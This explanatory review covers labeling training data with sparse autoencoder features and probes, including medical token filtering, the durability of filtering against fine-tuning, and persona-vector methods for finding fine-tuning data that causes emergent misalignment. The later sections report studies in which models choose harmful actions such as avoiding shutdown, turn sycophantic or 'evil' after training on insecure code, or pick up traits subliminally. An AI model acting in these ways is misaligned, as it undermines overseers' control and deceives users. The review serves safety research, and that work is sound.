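# Using a model's internal features to label the training data of its successors

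## What does it mean to label training data with a model's features?

A language model learns from more text than people could read. Developers therefore sort the text by machine before training starts, usually to remove spam and duplicates, and sometimes to keep out material that would teach a model something dangerous. Labeling with features is one way to do this. The developer runs the text through an existing model (the predecessor) and records which of its internal features activate on each passage. The developer then uses these records as labels to choose what a later model (the successor) trains on.

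### Activations and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes the most studied activations, the residual stream, as a shared channel that each layer reads and adds its output to. By the middle of the stack, the list for the word "code" carries information about the words before it, so it differs between a text about bank logins and one about software.

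Single entries in the list make poor labels because one entry often responds to several seemingly unrelated concepts. Researchers instead look for directions, which are weighted combinations of all the entries. They call a direction a feature when they treat it as standing for a concept. Barez and colleagues also require that changing the feature changes the model's behavior in a way that matches the concept. For labeling text, a feature only needs to correlate well with the concept.

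A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that finds many such directions at once, without anybody telling it which concepts to look for. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model of the AI company Anthropic. Let $\mathbf{x}$ be the activations for one token. The encoder turns them into one number for each of $F$ features:

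$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{enc}_{i} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{enc}_i\right)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so most features stay silent on most tokens. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activations as a fixed offset $\mathbf{c}$ plus a sum of directions $\mathbf{d}_i$, each multiplied by its feature's number:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{c} + f_1(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_1 + f_2(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + f_F(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_F$$

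Training adjusts the weights to make the following quantity small, on average over many tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i \|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2\, f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which penalizes feature activity, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Penalizing the number of active features would be more natural, but as Barez and colleagues explain, that number has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so it provides no signal for training. The penalty includes the length of each decoder direction because the SAE could otherwise lower the penalty without becoming sparser, by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening every direction to compensate.

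The largest of the three dictionaries had about 34 million features, but about 65% of them never fired on a sample of ten million tokens. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the dictionaries miss some of what the model computes.

One feature fired on the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations were nearly all on references to the bridge, while its weaker ones included similar bridges and other tourist attractions. Templeton and colleagues found that the other features they checked this way were also less specific at weaker activations, so a strong activation is much better evidence for a label than a weak one. They had more trouble measuring how reliably a feature fires whenever its concept is present.

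Newer designs enforce sparsity differently. A Top-k SAE keeps only the k largest activations on each token, and a JumpReLU SAE learns a separate cut-off for every feature. Researchers developed both partly because the penalty above lowers activations even where a feature is clearly present.

### Where the descriptions come from

After training, SAE features are identified only by number. In automated interpretation, a language model writes a description of each feature based on the text that activates it. The practice goes back to OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), which used GPT-4 to write and score a description of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, though most of the descriptions scored poorly.

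In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built the method for describing SAE features that many later projects follow. They ran ten million tokens through the model and kept the passages on which each feature fired. They showed 40 of these passages, each 32 tokens long, to a second model and asked it for a short description of the feature. A scoring model then used the description to pick out, from a mix of other passages, those on which the feature fires. Writing the descriptions cost about 200 dollars per million features.

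Feature descriptions written by language models can be wrong. Language models also grade the descriptions, and Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *DECODE* that nobody has a true description to grade against. The dictionaries in common use hold 16,384 to 262,144 features, too many to check by hand. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) manually checked 200 random features from one large SAE for the model Gemma 3 27B and found that 155 showed no coherent pattern in their strongest examples. The public description was accurate for 23 of the other 45, so only 11.5% of the sample had both a clear pattern and a correct description. The check covered one dictionary at one layer, and others may well be better. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, got sharper descriptions from agents that propose rival hypotheses and test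 them with new prompts. Still, a developer who picks features by searching their descriptions needs to read the underlying examples too.

### How a probe differs

A probe starts from the concept. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, defines it as a classifier that predicts some property from a model's internal representations, after training on examples annotated for that property. Usually the classifier is linear, and the probed model stays as it was, a point that Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, already made when they introduced the tool. For a passage of $n$ tokens, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) gives the simplest form as an average:

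$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x}_j$$

A probe does nearly the same arithmetic as an SAE encoder. Both multiply the activations by a list of weights and check whether the result is large. To make a probe, someone names a concept, collects labeled examples and fits the weights $\mathbf{w}$ to them, whereas an SAE learns each feature's weights by being trained to reconstruct activations, and the feature is described only afterwards. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend probes when the target concept is known and SAEs for finding out which concepts are present.

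### Turning one feature into a labeling function

The term "labeling function" comes from weak supervision, a branch of machine learning that trains classifiers without hand-labeled data. It means a quick but fallible rule that either labels an example or abstains. *Interactive Weak Supervision* (Boecking, Neiswanger et al., 2020) gives the example of sorting posts from internet newsgroups, where a rule that labels a post "space" whenever it contains the word "launch" would be correct for about 70% of the posts it labels.

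To make a labeling function from an SAE feature, the developer has to settle a few things. The layer comes first, since each SAE belongs to one place in the model. Templeton and colleagues took the middle of the stack because they expected abstract features there, whereas Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found later layers better for picking out medical text. Next comes pooling, the step from one number per token to one number per passage. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, take the maximum over all tokens. Last comes a threshold $\tau_i$. The vote of feature $i$ on a document $d$ is then

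$$v_i(d) = \begin{cases} \text{harmful} & \text{if } \max_t f_i(\mathbf{x}_t) > \tau_i \\ \text{abstain} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The function abstains below the threshold instead of labeling the text "harmless", because an inactive feature is only weak evidence that a text is harmless. For example, a feature for explosives doesn't show whether a text about fraud is harmful.

Suppose a developer wants to flag text that teaches fraud, and the corpus contains this invented twelve-word passage: "Say her account is locked. Ask for the code, then hang up." Each word counts as one token, and the threshold is 4 for each of three invented features. None of the features activates on the words missing from the table.

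| Feature | account | locked | code | hang | Maximum | Mean | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation | 0 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 1.0 | harmful |
| Passcodes and logins | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | abstain |
| Threats of violence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | abstain |

With a threshold of 2, the passcode feature would also vote, but it would probably vote on every bank's help pages too. Pooling matters just as much. If the same twelve words sat inside an otherwise innocent manual of 1,200 words, the maximum for the scam feature would still be 6, but its mean would drop to 0.01. But using the maximum also means that a single stray token can get a whole book flagged.

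### From votes to a trained successor

The developer chooses features relevant to the target, checks them against real text, and uses them to label a sample of the corpus. Labeling the whole corpus usually takes too much compute. Rathi and Radford, who used such a pipeline to keep medical knowledge out of small models, judged that it would with a nine-billion-parameter predecessor. When several features label the same passage, the developer can require a minimum number to agree or combine their labels with a label model. *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* (2026) recommends a label model because single functions are noisy and often cover little of the data.

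The developer uses the labeled sample to train a classifier that takes little compute to run, e.g., a probe on a much smaller model, and then runs it over the whole corpus. The features therefore affect most of the labels only through the classifier, which can learn their systematic errors along with the useful information they carry. With a small dataset, the developer can skip the classifier and use the features to label all the data directly.

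The developer then acts on the labels, and trains the successor on the result. The possible actions are:

- Remove: drop the flagged document, or replace the flagged tokens with a placeholder.
- Mask: leave the flagged tokens in place as context, but ignore the successor's prediction error on them.
- Tag: put a marker beside the passage, so that the successor learns the material together with a sign of its kind.
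- Reweight: make the passage count for less in training, or for more.
- Add more of: find or write further text of a kind that the labels show to be useful and scarce.

Masking and placeholders both go by the name of token filtering, since they act on chosen tokens and spare the rest of the document.

### Precision, recall, F1 and coverage

To know how good the labels are, the developer needs gold labels, which are trusted labels from outside the pipeline. For example, the developer might have gold labels for 10,000 passages, 100 of which are harmful, and a rule that flags a passage when at least two features indicate that it is harmful.

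| | Truly harmful | Truly harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more votes (flagged) | 60 | 20 |
| One vote | 15 | 305 |
| No vote | 25 | 9,575 |

Precision is the share of flagged passages that are truly harmful, here 60 of 80, or 75%. Recall is the share of harmful passages that the rule flags, here 60 of 100, or 60%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, $2PR/(P+R)$, which is 0.67. Coverage is the share of passages on which at least one function votes, which is 400 of 10,000, or 4%. Among harmful passages, coverage is 75%, and recall is lower than this because the rule requires a second vote. The other 25 harmful passages received no votes, so changing how votes are counted would not identify them.

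Accuracy would not show any of this, because a rule that never flagged anything would be right on 99% of these passages. F1 has a weakness too, because it depends on how common the harmful passages are. If 1,000 of the 10,000 were harmful and the features behaved as before, F1 would rise to 0.74. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), which scores single SAE features against known labels, corrects F1 for this reason.

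### Why not ask a model about every document?

A developer could prompt a language model with each document and a question about it, but this is expensive over a large corpus, and every new question requires another pass. One pass through an SAE records thousands of features at once, and the developer can reuse the record. When Jiang and colleagues used both methods to describe differences between datasets, prompting cost two to eight times as much as using SAEs. That ratio may not apply to filtering, and SAEs still cost more to run than ordinary text embeddings.

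Features also give a reading for every token. A prompted model typically gives one label per document, so the developer must keep or discard the whole document. Document labels are fairly easy to get, as Rathi and Radford note, but it is much less obvious where to get token labels, which SAE features provide as a by-product.

The last attraction is that a dictionary may hold concepts nobody thought to ask about. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that SAEs are useful for finding such concepts, even if simpler tools beat them on concepts that somebody can name beforehand. Jiang and colleagues, for example, looked for features that tend to occur together in 10,000 examples from the fine-tuning data of the model Tulu-3, and found that mathematical prompts went with a "hope" feature in the responses. The cause was a stock phrase, "I hope it is correct", in the answers to math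 problems. Tulu-3 had learned to use the phrase, even on some coding questions. When they asked a language model to look for correlations in the same data, it missed this one.

A given dictionary may not contain the harmful concepts. The one that Jiang and colleagues used has 65,536 features but came with only 61,521 descriptions, possibly because its supplier, the interpretability company Goodfire, had removed many of the harmful ones.

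## Has a pretraining corpus been labeled this way, and what did it change?

A pretraining corpus has been labeled this way, but only for small models. In January 2026 Rathi and Radford labeled medical text with SAE features, trained a classifier on the labels and used it to filter a pretraining corpus. The largest model they trained on the filtered data, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored near chance on medical exams and about as well as a model trained on unfiltered data on subjects outside medicine and biology.

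Medicine served as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Small models learn enough of it for exam scores to show a difference, and it is closely related to biology, where collateral damage should appear first.

### From SAE features to token labels

Rathi and Radford used Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight Google model, as the predecessor, with a ready-made SAE that had about 16,000 features at layer 31. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a description of each feature, and Claude Sonnet 4 sorted the descriptions into medical and non-medical. The definition of medicine was fairly narrow, including symptoms, treatments, human physiology, virology and neurology but excluding psychology, public health, pregnancy and healthcare policy. Rathi and Radford also dropped every feature whose description scored below 0.9 on one of Paulo and colleagues' automatic tests, which left about 600 medical features.

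A token gets the label "medical" if at least two of these features fire strongly on it, which here means four standard deviations above the feature's mean:

$$\#\{\, i \in M : f_i(\mathbf{x}_t) \ge \mu_i + 4\sigma_i \,\} \ge 2$$

$M$ is the set of medical features, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of feature $i$'s activation. One feature was not enough to identify medical text, partly because broad health features also activate on biochemistry text.

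Any token next to a medical one is then labeled medical too if at least one medical feature is above zero on it, and this repeats until no labels change. In the phrase "insert the catheter", perhaps only "catheter" passes the high threshold at first. The word "the" is next to it, so a weak activation is enough to label it medical, and "insert" can then be labeled the same way. Without this step, the labels would cover medical keywords but miss the instructions around them.

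Rathi and Radford chose the cut-offs mostly by inspecting the output. They describe the resulting labels as noisy in systematic ways, which matters later.

### A classifier cheap enough for the whole corpus

Rathi and Radford trained a small classifier instead of running the SAE over everything, which would have taken more compute. They also cite evidence that simple probes classify text better than SAE features do. They ran the SAE on a sample of 128,000 documents, about three quarters of them academic papers and the rest web pages, and trained the classifier on 8.2 million tokens from that sample, half of them medical.

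The classifier needs the words on both sides of a token. Whether "virus" belongs to medicine or to computer security may become clear only later in the sentence, but an ordinary language model computes a token's activations from the preceding text alone. Rathi and Radford therefore trained small models in pairs, one on left-to-right text and one on right-to-left text. They joined the two models' activations for each token and fitted a linear probe to the result.

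| Model under the probe | F1, validation | F1, test |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-large, an off-the-shelf model with 395M parameters | 0.794 | 0.812 |
| A 65M model of similar type, trained on educational web pages | 0.808 | 0.834 |
| Two-direction pair, 61M parameters each | 0.830 | 0.880 |
| The same, with half its training text from PubMed, a library of medical papers | 0.834 | 0.877 |
| Two-direction pair, 113M each | 0.844 | 0.885 |
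| Two-direction pair, 224M each (final) | 0.856 | 0.894 |

Using both directions produced the largest single gain. Extra medical text hardly helped and slightly lowered the test score. The test set, like the corpus, contains only web pages.

These scores measure agreement with the SAE's labels, not with human judgment. The validation score also overstates performance on ordinary web text, because half of the validation tokens are medical, a far larger share than in such text.

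The classifiers' improvements carried over to the successors. Rathi and Radford set each of these classifiers to flag exactly 20% of the tokens and trained models on the resulting data. The classifiers with higher scores generally suppressed the models' medical ability while doing less damage to their other abilities.

### What filtering did to the successors

The successors ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and trained on FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages. Rathi and Radford compared four treatments: leaving the corpus alone, dropping whole documents, masking the flagged tokens, and replacing the flagged tokens with a placeholder, which they call removal. For the document filter, they trained a separate probe on labels from Claude Sonnet 4.

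Their main measure is compute slowdown. Suppose a filtered model trained with compute $C_f$ predicts medical text as badly as an unfiltered model trained with much less compute, $C_b$. The slowdown is then

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C_f}{C_b}$$

For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, the slowdown was about 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering, and it grew with model size. Assuming that developers give a larger model proportionally more text, so that compute grows with the square of model size, the document-filtered model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters. The model trained with token removal predicts it about as well as an unfiltered one with 22 million.

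Filtering tokens worked better than filtering documents because medical text is scattered across documents. Only about 23% of the documents had no medical tokens, while in 37% more than a tenth of the tokens were medical. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but by the SAE's labels only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Filtering by document therefore removed a good deal of non-medical text and still left medical passages in documents about other things.

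The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, MedMCQA and MedQA-USMLE. When Claude Sonnet 4 graded answers to open health questions, the models with token filtering were correct up to 20 times less often than the unfiltered model. One of them attributed botulism to "Bullying, peer pressure, and social media". Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology but not in other sciences or the humanities.

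The filter has to be ready before training starts. In runs with models of up to 521 million parameters, starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it roughly ten times less effective.

### Can fine-tuning bring the knowledge back?

The 7,000-fold slowdown applies to learning that much medicine from scratch on the filtered corpus. Someone with the model's weights can fine-tune it on medical papers instead, which takes far less compute.

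Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models on PubMed text until each predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model did. For comparison, they included RMU, an unlearning method that pushes a finished model's activations on the unwanted subject toward random values. At 1.8 billion parameters, document filtering took 1.5 times as many fine-tuning tokens to undo as RMU, token masking 3 times as many and token removal 13 times. Before fine-tuning, the RMU model had the highest medical prediction error, three times that of the token-removal model, but most of that difference disappeared within a few steps.

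Ten months later, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) rebuilt the token filter in *DETER*, using the same SAE recipe but requiring three active features per token instead of two. They focused mainly on their own method, which filters out documents and then, once every 50 training steps, updates the model to make it worse at predicting some of the removed documents. The table shows how many million PubMed tokens it took to undo each treatment.

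| Model size | Document filtering | Token filtering | RMU | Document filtering plus suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113M | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224M | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521M | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030M | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Token filtering again lasted longer than document filtering, 1.3 times as long at the smallest model size and 2.2 times at the largest. This confirms the direction of the original result, but Rathi and Radford's figures imply a factor of nearly nine. Several differences between the experiments could explain the gap, though no run tested them separately. Rathi and Radford's figure comes from a larger model, and Glarou and Jaggi used a different optimizer. Glarou and Jaggi's document filter was also harsh, removing 20% of the corpus, while their token filter hid 15% at all but the largest size.

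All the amounts are small. The 0.23 million tokens that undid token filtering in the largest model are about as much text as two novels, or a thousandth of a percent of its pretraining tokens. But when the filtered 521-million-parameter models could again predict PubMed text well, they were still clearly worse than the unfiltered model at predicting correct answers to medical questions, and the token-filtered model was further behind than the document-filtered one. Some of the quick recovery probably comes from learning how medical papers are written rather than relearning medicine.

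The largest tests of filtering have filtered whole documents. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), models with 6.9 billion parameters, pretrained without text related to biological threats, withstood fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of such text. They could still use the information when it appeared in the prompt, for example from a search tool, so filtering can't be the only safeguard. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026) still treats Rathi and Radford's models as the most relevant evidence on scale. Feature-based labels therefore remain untested in pretraining at close to the size of a commercial model.

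### Does a filtered model know what to refuse?

A developer may want a model to decline questions on the filtered subject instead of making up answers. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse health questions and answer everyday requests. The model trained with token removal refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests, although one might expect a model to have trouble recognizing a subject filtered from its training data. The document-filtered model generalized badly and refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

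Their explanation is that the task only requires telling familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. If that is right, the benefit should disappear when the model has to distinguish topics within the unfamiliar subject. Probes on the token-filtered models did have trouble separating neurology from infectious disease.

Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, studied one of these harder distinctions, between hazardous biology and ordinary virology. Their method keeps the hazardous text and puts a marker in front of it. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to answer a hazardous question when the marker is present and refuse it when the marker is absent. In open-ended tests, a 14-billion-parameter model trained this way refused 88% of hazardous questions and 30% of virology questions, compared with 95% and 48% for plain refusal training. To test whether knowledge explained this selectivity,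 they varied the share of correct answers in the fine-tuning data from 30% to 100%. Models that retained more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing only the hazardous questions, with a rank correlation of 0.54 over 24 runs.

The two results are compatible because removing data on a subject makes it easy for a model to refuse the whole subject, but the model needs knowledge of the subject to make fine distinctions within it. The marker method leaves that knowledge in the weights, so it suits only models that the developer keeps on its own servers.

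### How much do wrong labels matter?

Rathi and Radford first tested random errors. They took the final classifier's decisions on the corpus and flipped each one with probability $r$. The classifier already disagreed with the SAE's labels on 11% of tokens, so with accuracy $a = 0.89$ the total error rate becomes

$$1 - a(1-r) - r(1-a)$$

Flipping 5% of the decisions raises the error rate from 11% to about 15%. Small increases like this made the filter much less effective, but further errors made little difference once the error rate was high.

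One remedy is to lower the classifier's threshold so that it catches nearly all medical text, along with a lot of harmless text. A large enough model can still learn the harmless subjects from what remains, but it has little medical text to learn from. In runs with up to 521 million parameters, this worked better as the models grew, though performance fell somewhat on everything. For Glarou and Jaggi's document filter, the threshold with the best F1 would have left 15% of medical documents in the corpus. They chose a lower threshold that caught 99% of them, but more than half of the documents it flagged were not medical.

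Coarse labels did less harm than random errors. Instead of using the SAE, Rathi and Radford had Claude Sonnet 4 label whole sentences or documents, gave every token the label of the text around it, and trained the token classifier on those labels. The resulting filters were only slightly worse, although they fell further behind as the models grew. The SAE was therefore not essential here, which helps developers whose SAE lacks the right features. Most of the advantage over document filtering came from filtering token by token, and a prompted model could have supplied the labels for that nearly as well.

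The last test concerned weak-to-strong generalization, in which a stronger model learns from a weaker model's labels and becomes more accurate than the weaker model. Rathi and Radford trained a weak classifier on a 13-million-parameter pair of models, had it label fresh text, and trained the 224-million-parameter classifier on those labels. The stronger classifier did better than the weak one when trained on token labels, but consistently worse when trained on document labels. One reason may be that a document supplies only one label while its tokens supply hundreds, so the stronger classifier has fewer labels over which to average out mistakes.

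Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out when a student can outdo its teacher, for squared error and a simple linear student. Let $f$ be the correct labels, $e$ the teacher's errors, and $P$ the operation that keeps only what the student is able to represent. Then

$$\text{student's error} = \|f - Pf\|^2 + \|Pe\|^2$$

$$\text{teacher's error} = \|e - Pe\|^2 + \|Pe\|^2$$

Both errors include $\|Pe\|^2$, the teacher's mistakes that the student can represent and therefore copies. The student has a lower error than the teacher if the mistakes it cannot copy are larger than the part of the truth it cannot learn. The teacher's accuracy alone doesn't determine whether this happens. In one of Li and Cai's examples, two groups of teachers have the same average error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one group and 6 with the other. *Trust Functions* (2026) also lists inherited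 systematic mistakes among the known limits of learning from weak labels.

This is why the flip test is too optimistic about real labeling errors. If toxicology makes up 5% of the medical text in a corpus, a filter that misses 5% of medical tokens at random has the same 95% recall as one that misses all the toxicology and nothing else. The successor trains on one toxicology token in twenty with the first filter and on all of them with the second. The average error on medical text might hardly differ between the two.

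Training the probe widens the difference between random and systematic label errors. Random flips follow no pattern in the text, so a probe with enough examples mostly averages them out. If 20% of all labels are flipped, medical tokens are still labeled "medical" 80% of the time. But if the SAE has no feature for toxicology, toxicology tokens are labeled "harmless" nearly every time, and the probe learns to classify them as harmless.

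Rathi and Radford's weak-to-strong test covers some systematic error, since a weak classifier's mistakes follow patterns. The stronger token classifier overcame some of them. But it was trained to match the SAE's labels, so the test could not reveal a subject that the SAE had missed.

### Text about a subject and text that teaches it

The classifier decides whether a token is about medicine, but the developer wants to know whether training on it makes the successor better at medicine. Rathi and Radford acknowledge this difference, and that some influential text may pass the filter because it contains no medical knowledge itself. Their results suggest that a token's topic is a good enough proxy for its effect on medical ability. Topic may be a worse proxy for skills such as planning or hacking, which a model can learn from text on many subjects.

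Data attribution measures the effect of training text more directly, by estimating how the model would have turned out without a given piece. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) write that neither the words nor the meaning of a text usually predicts its influence on behavior. They took a seven-billion-parameter model that had trained on filtered data, fine-tuned it on 130 million tokens of mostly biosecurity-related text, and traced its performance on biosecurity questions back to single tokens. Retraining it without the most influential 10% of tokens raised its error on the questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed 10% at random. They did not compare this with a topic classifier, so the experiment doesn't show how much one would have missed.

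Attribution is hard to use as a replacement because the method behind this result, MAGIC, works backward through a complete training run and can't label anything until it has one to analyze. In a test on the small model GPT-2, MAGIC's predictions correlated at 0.98 with what happened when Quirke and colleagues retrained the model. The correlations for three methods that use less compute were between 0.18 and 0.39.

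Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, study how a model can pass a trait to another through training data that seems unrelated to the trait. A filter that looks for the trait in the text would find nothing to flag. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether, in practice, dangerous abilities can emerge from data that a filter has approved.

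In Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtering removed unwanted capabilities more effectively as the successor models grew, but that trend could reverse at larger scales, since a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. The labelers, Gemma 2 9B and Claude, were also far more capable than the models trained on the data they labeled. A developer building its most capable model yet has no labeler with that advantage.

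### Adding text instead of removing it

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering works better against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviors. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) compared filtering with the opposite approach. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models and gave them scenarios in which an AI assistant must choose between an acceptable action and a harmful but tempting one, such as avoiding shutdown.

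The unfiltered model picked the harmful action 45% of the time. Filtering out most text about AI lowered this to 31%. Leaving that text in and adding synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well, which made up about 1% of the training data, lowered it to 9%. On questions for which Tice and colleagues had written no matching documents, the figures were 40%, 22% and 6%. The difference persisted after later training for safety and helpfulness. When prompted to behave well, the unfiltered model still picked the harmful action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with the added documents. Adding the documents lowered scores on general benchmarks by at most four percentage points, and most of the benefit remained when they were added only during the last tenth of pretraining.

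Filtering out medical text is meant to make a model fail at medicine, but a model trained without examples of how an AI should behave will still behave in some way, and it won't have those examples to follow. Tice and colleagues filtered with a list of words, so a filter built on features might improve on the 31%.

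## Can features find the fine-tuning data that will change a model's behavior?

Features can often find the fine-tuning examples that will change a model's behavior if the change comes from a recognizable group of examples. When the cause is spread across the whole dataset, removing the highest-scoring examples has worked little better than removing random ones.

Fine-tuning a model on insecure code or bad medical advice can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Topic labels are therefore less useful for fine-tuning data than for pretraining data. The developer needs labels for how each example will change the model's character.

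### Persona vectors

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built such a label in *Persona Vectors*. A persona vector is a direction in activation space associated with a character trait, such as evil, sycophancy (flattering users or giving in to them) or a tendency to make things up. Finding one takes only the trait's name and a short description. A language model turns these into pairs of opposite instructions, such as to be evil or to be helpful, and a list of questions. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of instruction, and a judge model discards the answers that don't fit their instruction. The persona vector is then a difference between two averages:

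$$\mathbf{v} = \bar{\mathbf{a}}_{\text{with trait}} - \bar{\mathbf{a}}_{\text{without trait}}$$

Here $\mathbf{a}$ is the activations at one layer, averaged over the tokens of an answer. The vector works as a probe without needing hand-labeled examples.

A training example consists of a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$. To score it, the model first writes its own answer $y'$ to the same prompt. The score, called the projection difference, is

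$$\text{PD}(x,y) = \mathbf{v} \cdot \left[\mathbf{a}(x,y) - \mathbf{a}(x,y')\right]$$

The projection difference subtracts the score of the model's own answer because training a model on something it would have said anyway changes it little. Suppose one training answer scores 6 along the sycophancy vector and the model's own answer to the same prompt scores 5. For a second prompt, the training answer scores 4 and the model's own answer scores 0. The second training answer is less sycophantic, but its projection difference is 4 instead of 1, so it should change the model more.

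Chen and colleagues found that a dataset's average projection difference, computed before training, predicted how strongly the trait would appear afterwards. They also scored examples from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of real chatbot conversations. Fine-tuning on the highest-scoring examples raised the trait more than fine-tuning on random ones. This often held even after a language model had removed conversations that openly displayed the trait. Some of the high-scoring examples would be easy to overlook, such as requests for romantic role-play, which scored high for sycophancy, and answers to vague questions, which scored high for making things up.

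### From influence functions to a dot product

Projection difference looks like a rule of thumb, but Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, derive it from influence functions, a standard form of data attribution. An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more. Usually the change in question is the model's error on a particular test text, and the method then tends to pick training examples that share words with that text. Kowal and colleagues instead ask how much the example would change the activation of a concept, $f_{\mathbf{v}}(x) = \mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{a}(x)$, where $\mathbf{v}$ can be a persona vector, a probe or an SAE feature. For a training example $z$ and a test input $x$, the influence is

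$$\mathcal{I}_{\mathbf{v}}(z) = -\nabla_\theta f_{\mathbf{v}}(x)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z)$$

The last factor is the gradient of the training loss on $z$ with respect to the weights $\theta$. Training moves the weights against this gradient, so the formula has a minus sign, which Kowal and colleagues leave out of their version. The first factor measures how a change in the weights affects the concept's activation. The middle factor is the inverse of $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and it accounts for some weights moving more easily than others.

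Three simplifications lead from this formula to projection difference.

The first step is to replace $H$ with the identity matrix, which treats all weights as equally easy to change. The influence then becomes a dot product of two gradients.

Second, note that both gradients pass through the activations at the chosen layer. If $J_x$ and $J_z$ describe how these activations respond to the weights on the test input and on the training example, then

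$$\mathcal{I}_{\mathbf{v}}(z) \approx -\mathbf{v}^\top J_x J_z^\top\, \nabla_{\mathbf{a}} \mathcal{L}(z)$$

The product $J_x J_z^\top$ describes how much of what the model learns from $z$ carries over to $x$. Replacing it with the identity as well assumes that all of it carries over unchanged, and leaves $-\mathbf{v} \cdot \nabla_{\mathbf{a}} \mathcal{L}(z)$.

Third, $-\nabla_{\mathbf{a}} \mathcal{L}(z)$ is the direction in which moving the activations makes the training answer more likely. The activations on the training answer minus those on the model's own answer give a rough estimate of this direction. Substituting this estimate gives the projection difference, up to a constant.

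An even simpler score, which Kowal and colleagues call the vector filter, leaves out the model's own answer and uses only $\mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{a}(x,y)$. In the example with scores of 6 and 4, it would rank the two answers in the wrong order.

| Method | Seconds per 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 |
| Projection difference | 142 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |
| Ordinary influence function | 1,161 |

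The last two times don't include estimating $H^{-1}$, which takes a lot of compute and memory for a large model. Projection difference takes longer than the vector filter mainly because the model has to generate an answer to every prompt.

### Retraining without the flagged examples

The second simplification is the most doubtful, since what a model learns from math problems may not carry over unchanged to a question about revenge. Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on four datasets, one each of extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and flawed solutions to grade-school math problems. Half of each dataset was harmless. They ranked the examples by each method, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B either without the top-ranked examples or on those alone. A judge model rated how evil the fine-tuned model's answers were, from 0 to 100.

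Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially lowered the rating, and Concept Influence gave the best results on all four datasets. Training on only the top 10% to 20% of examples could produce a more evil model than training on the full dataset. With insecure code, the rating rose from about 1 for the full dataset to about 10 for the selected examples.

The two shortcuts beat ordinary influence functions on opinions and medical advice, where the training text resembles the behavior being measured. On the flawed math, the vector filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples, and projection difference was less reliable than the influence-based methods. In one flawed solution, Natalia sells twice as many clips in May as in April, but in the problem she sells half as many. Such an answer doesn't sound evil, so its activations are unlikely to point along the evil vector,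 even if training on many of them makes the model worse.

For sycophancy, projection difference was the best method on opinions and medical advice. Kowal and colleagues suspect this is because the model was already somewhat sycophantic, which makes subtracting its own answer more useful.

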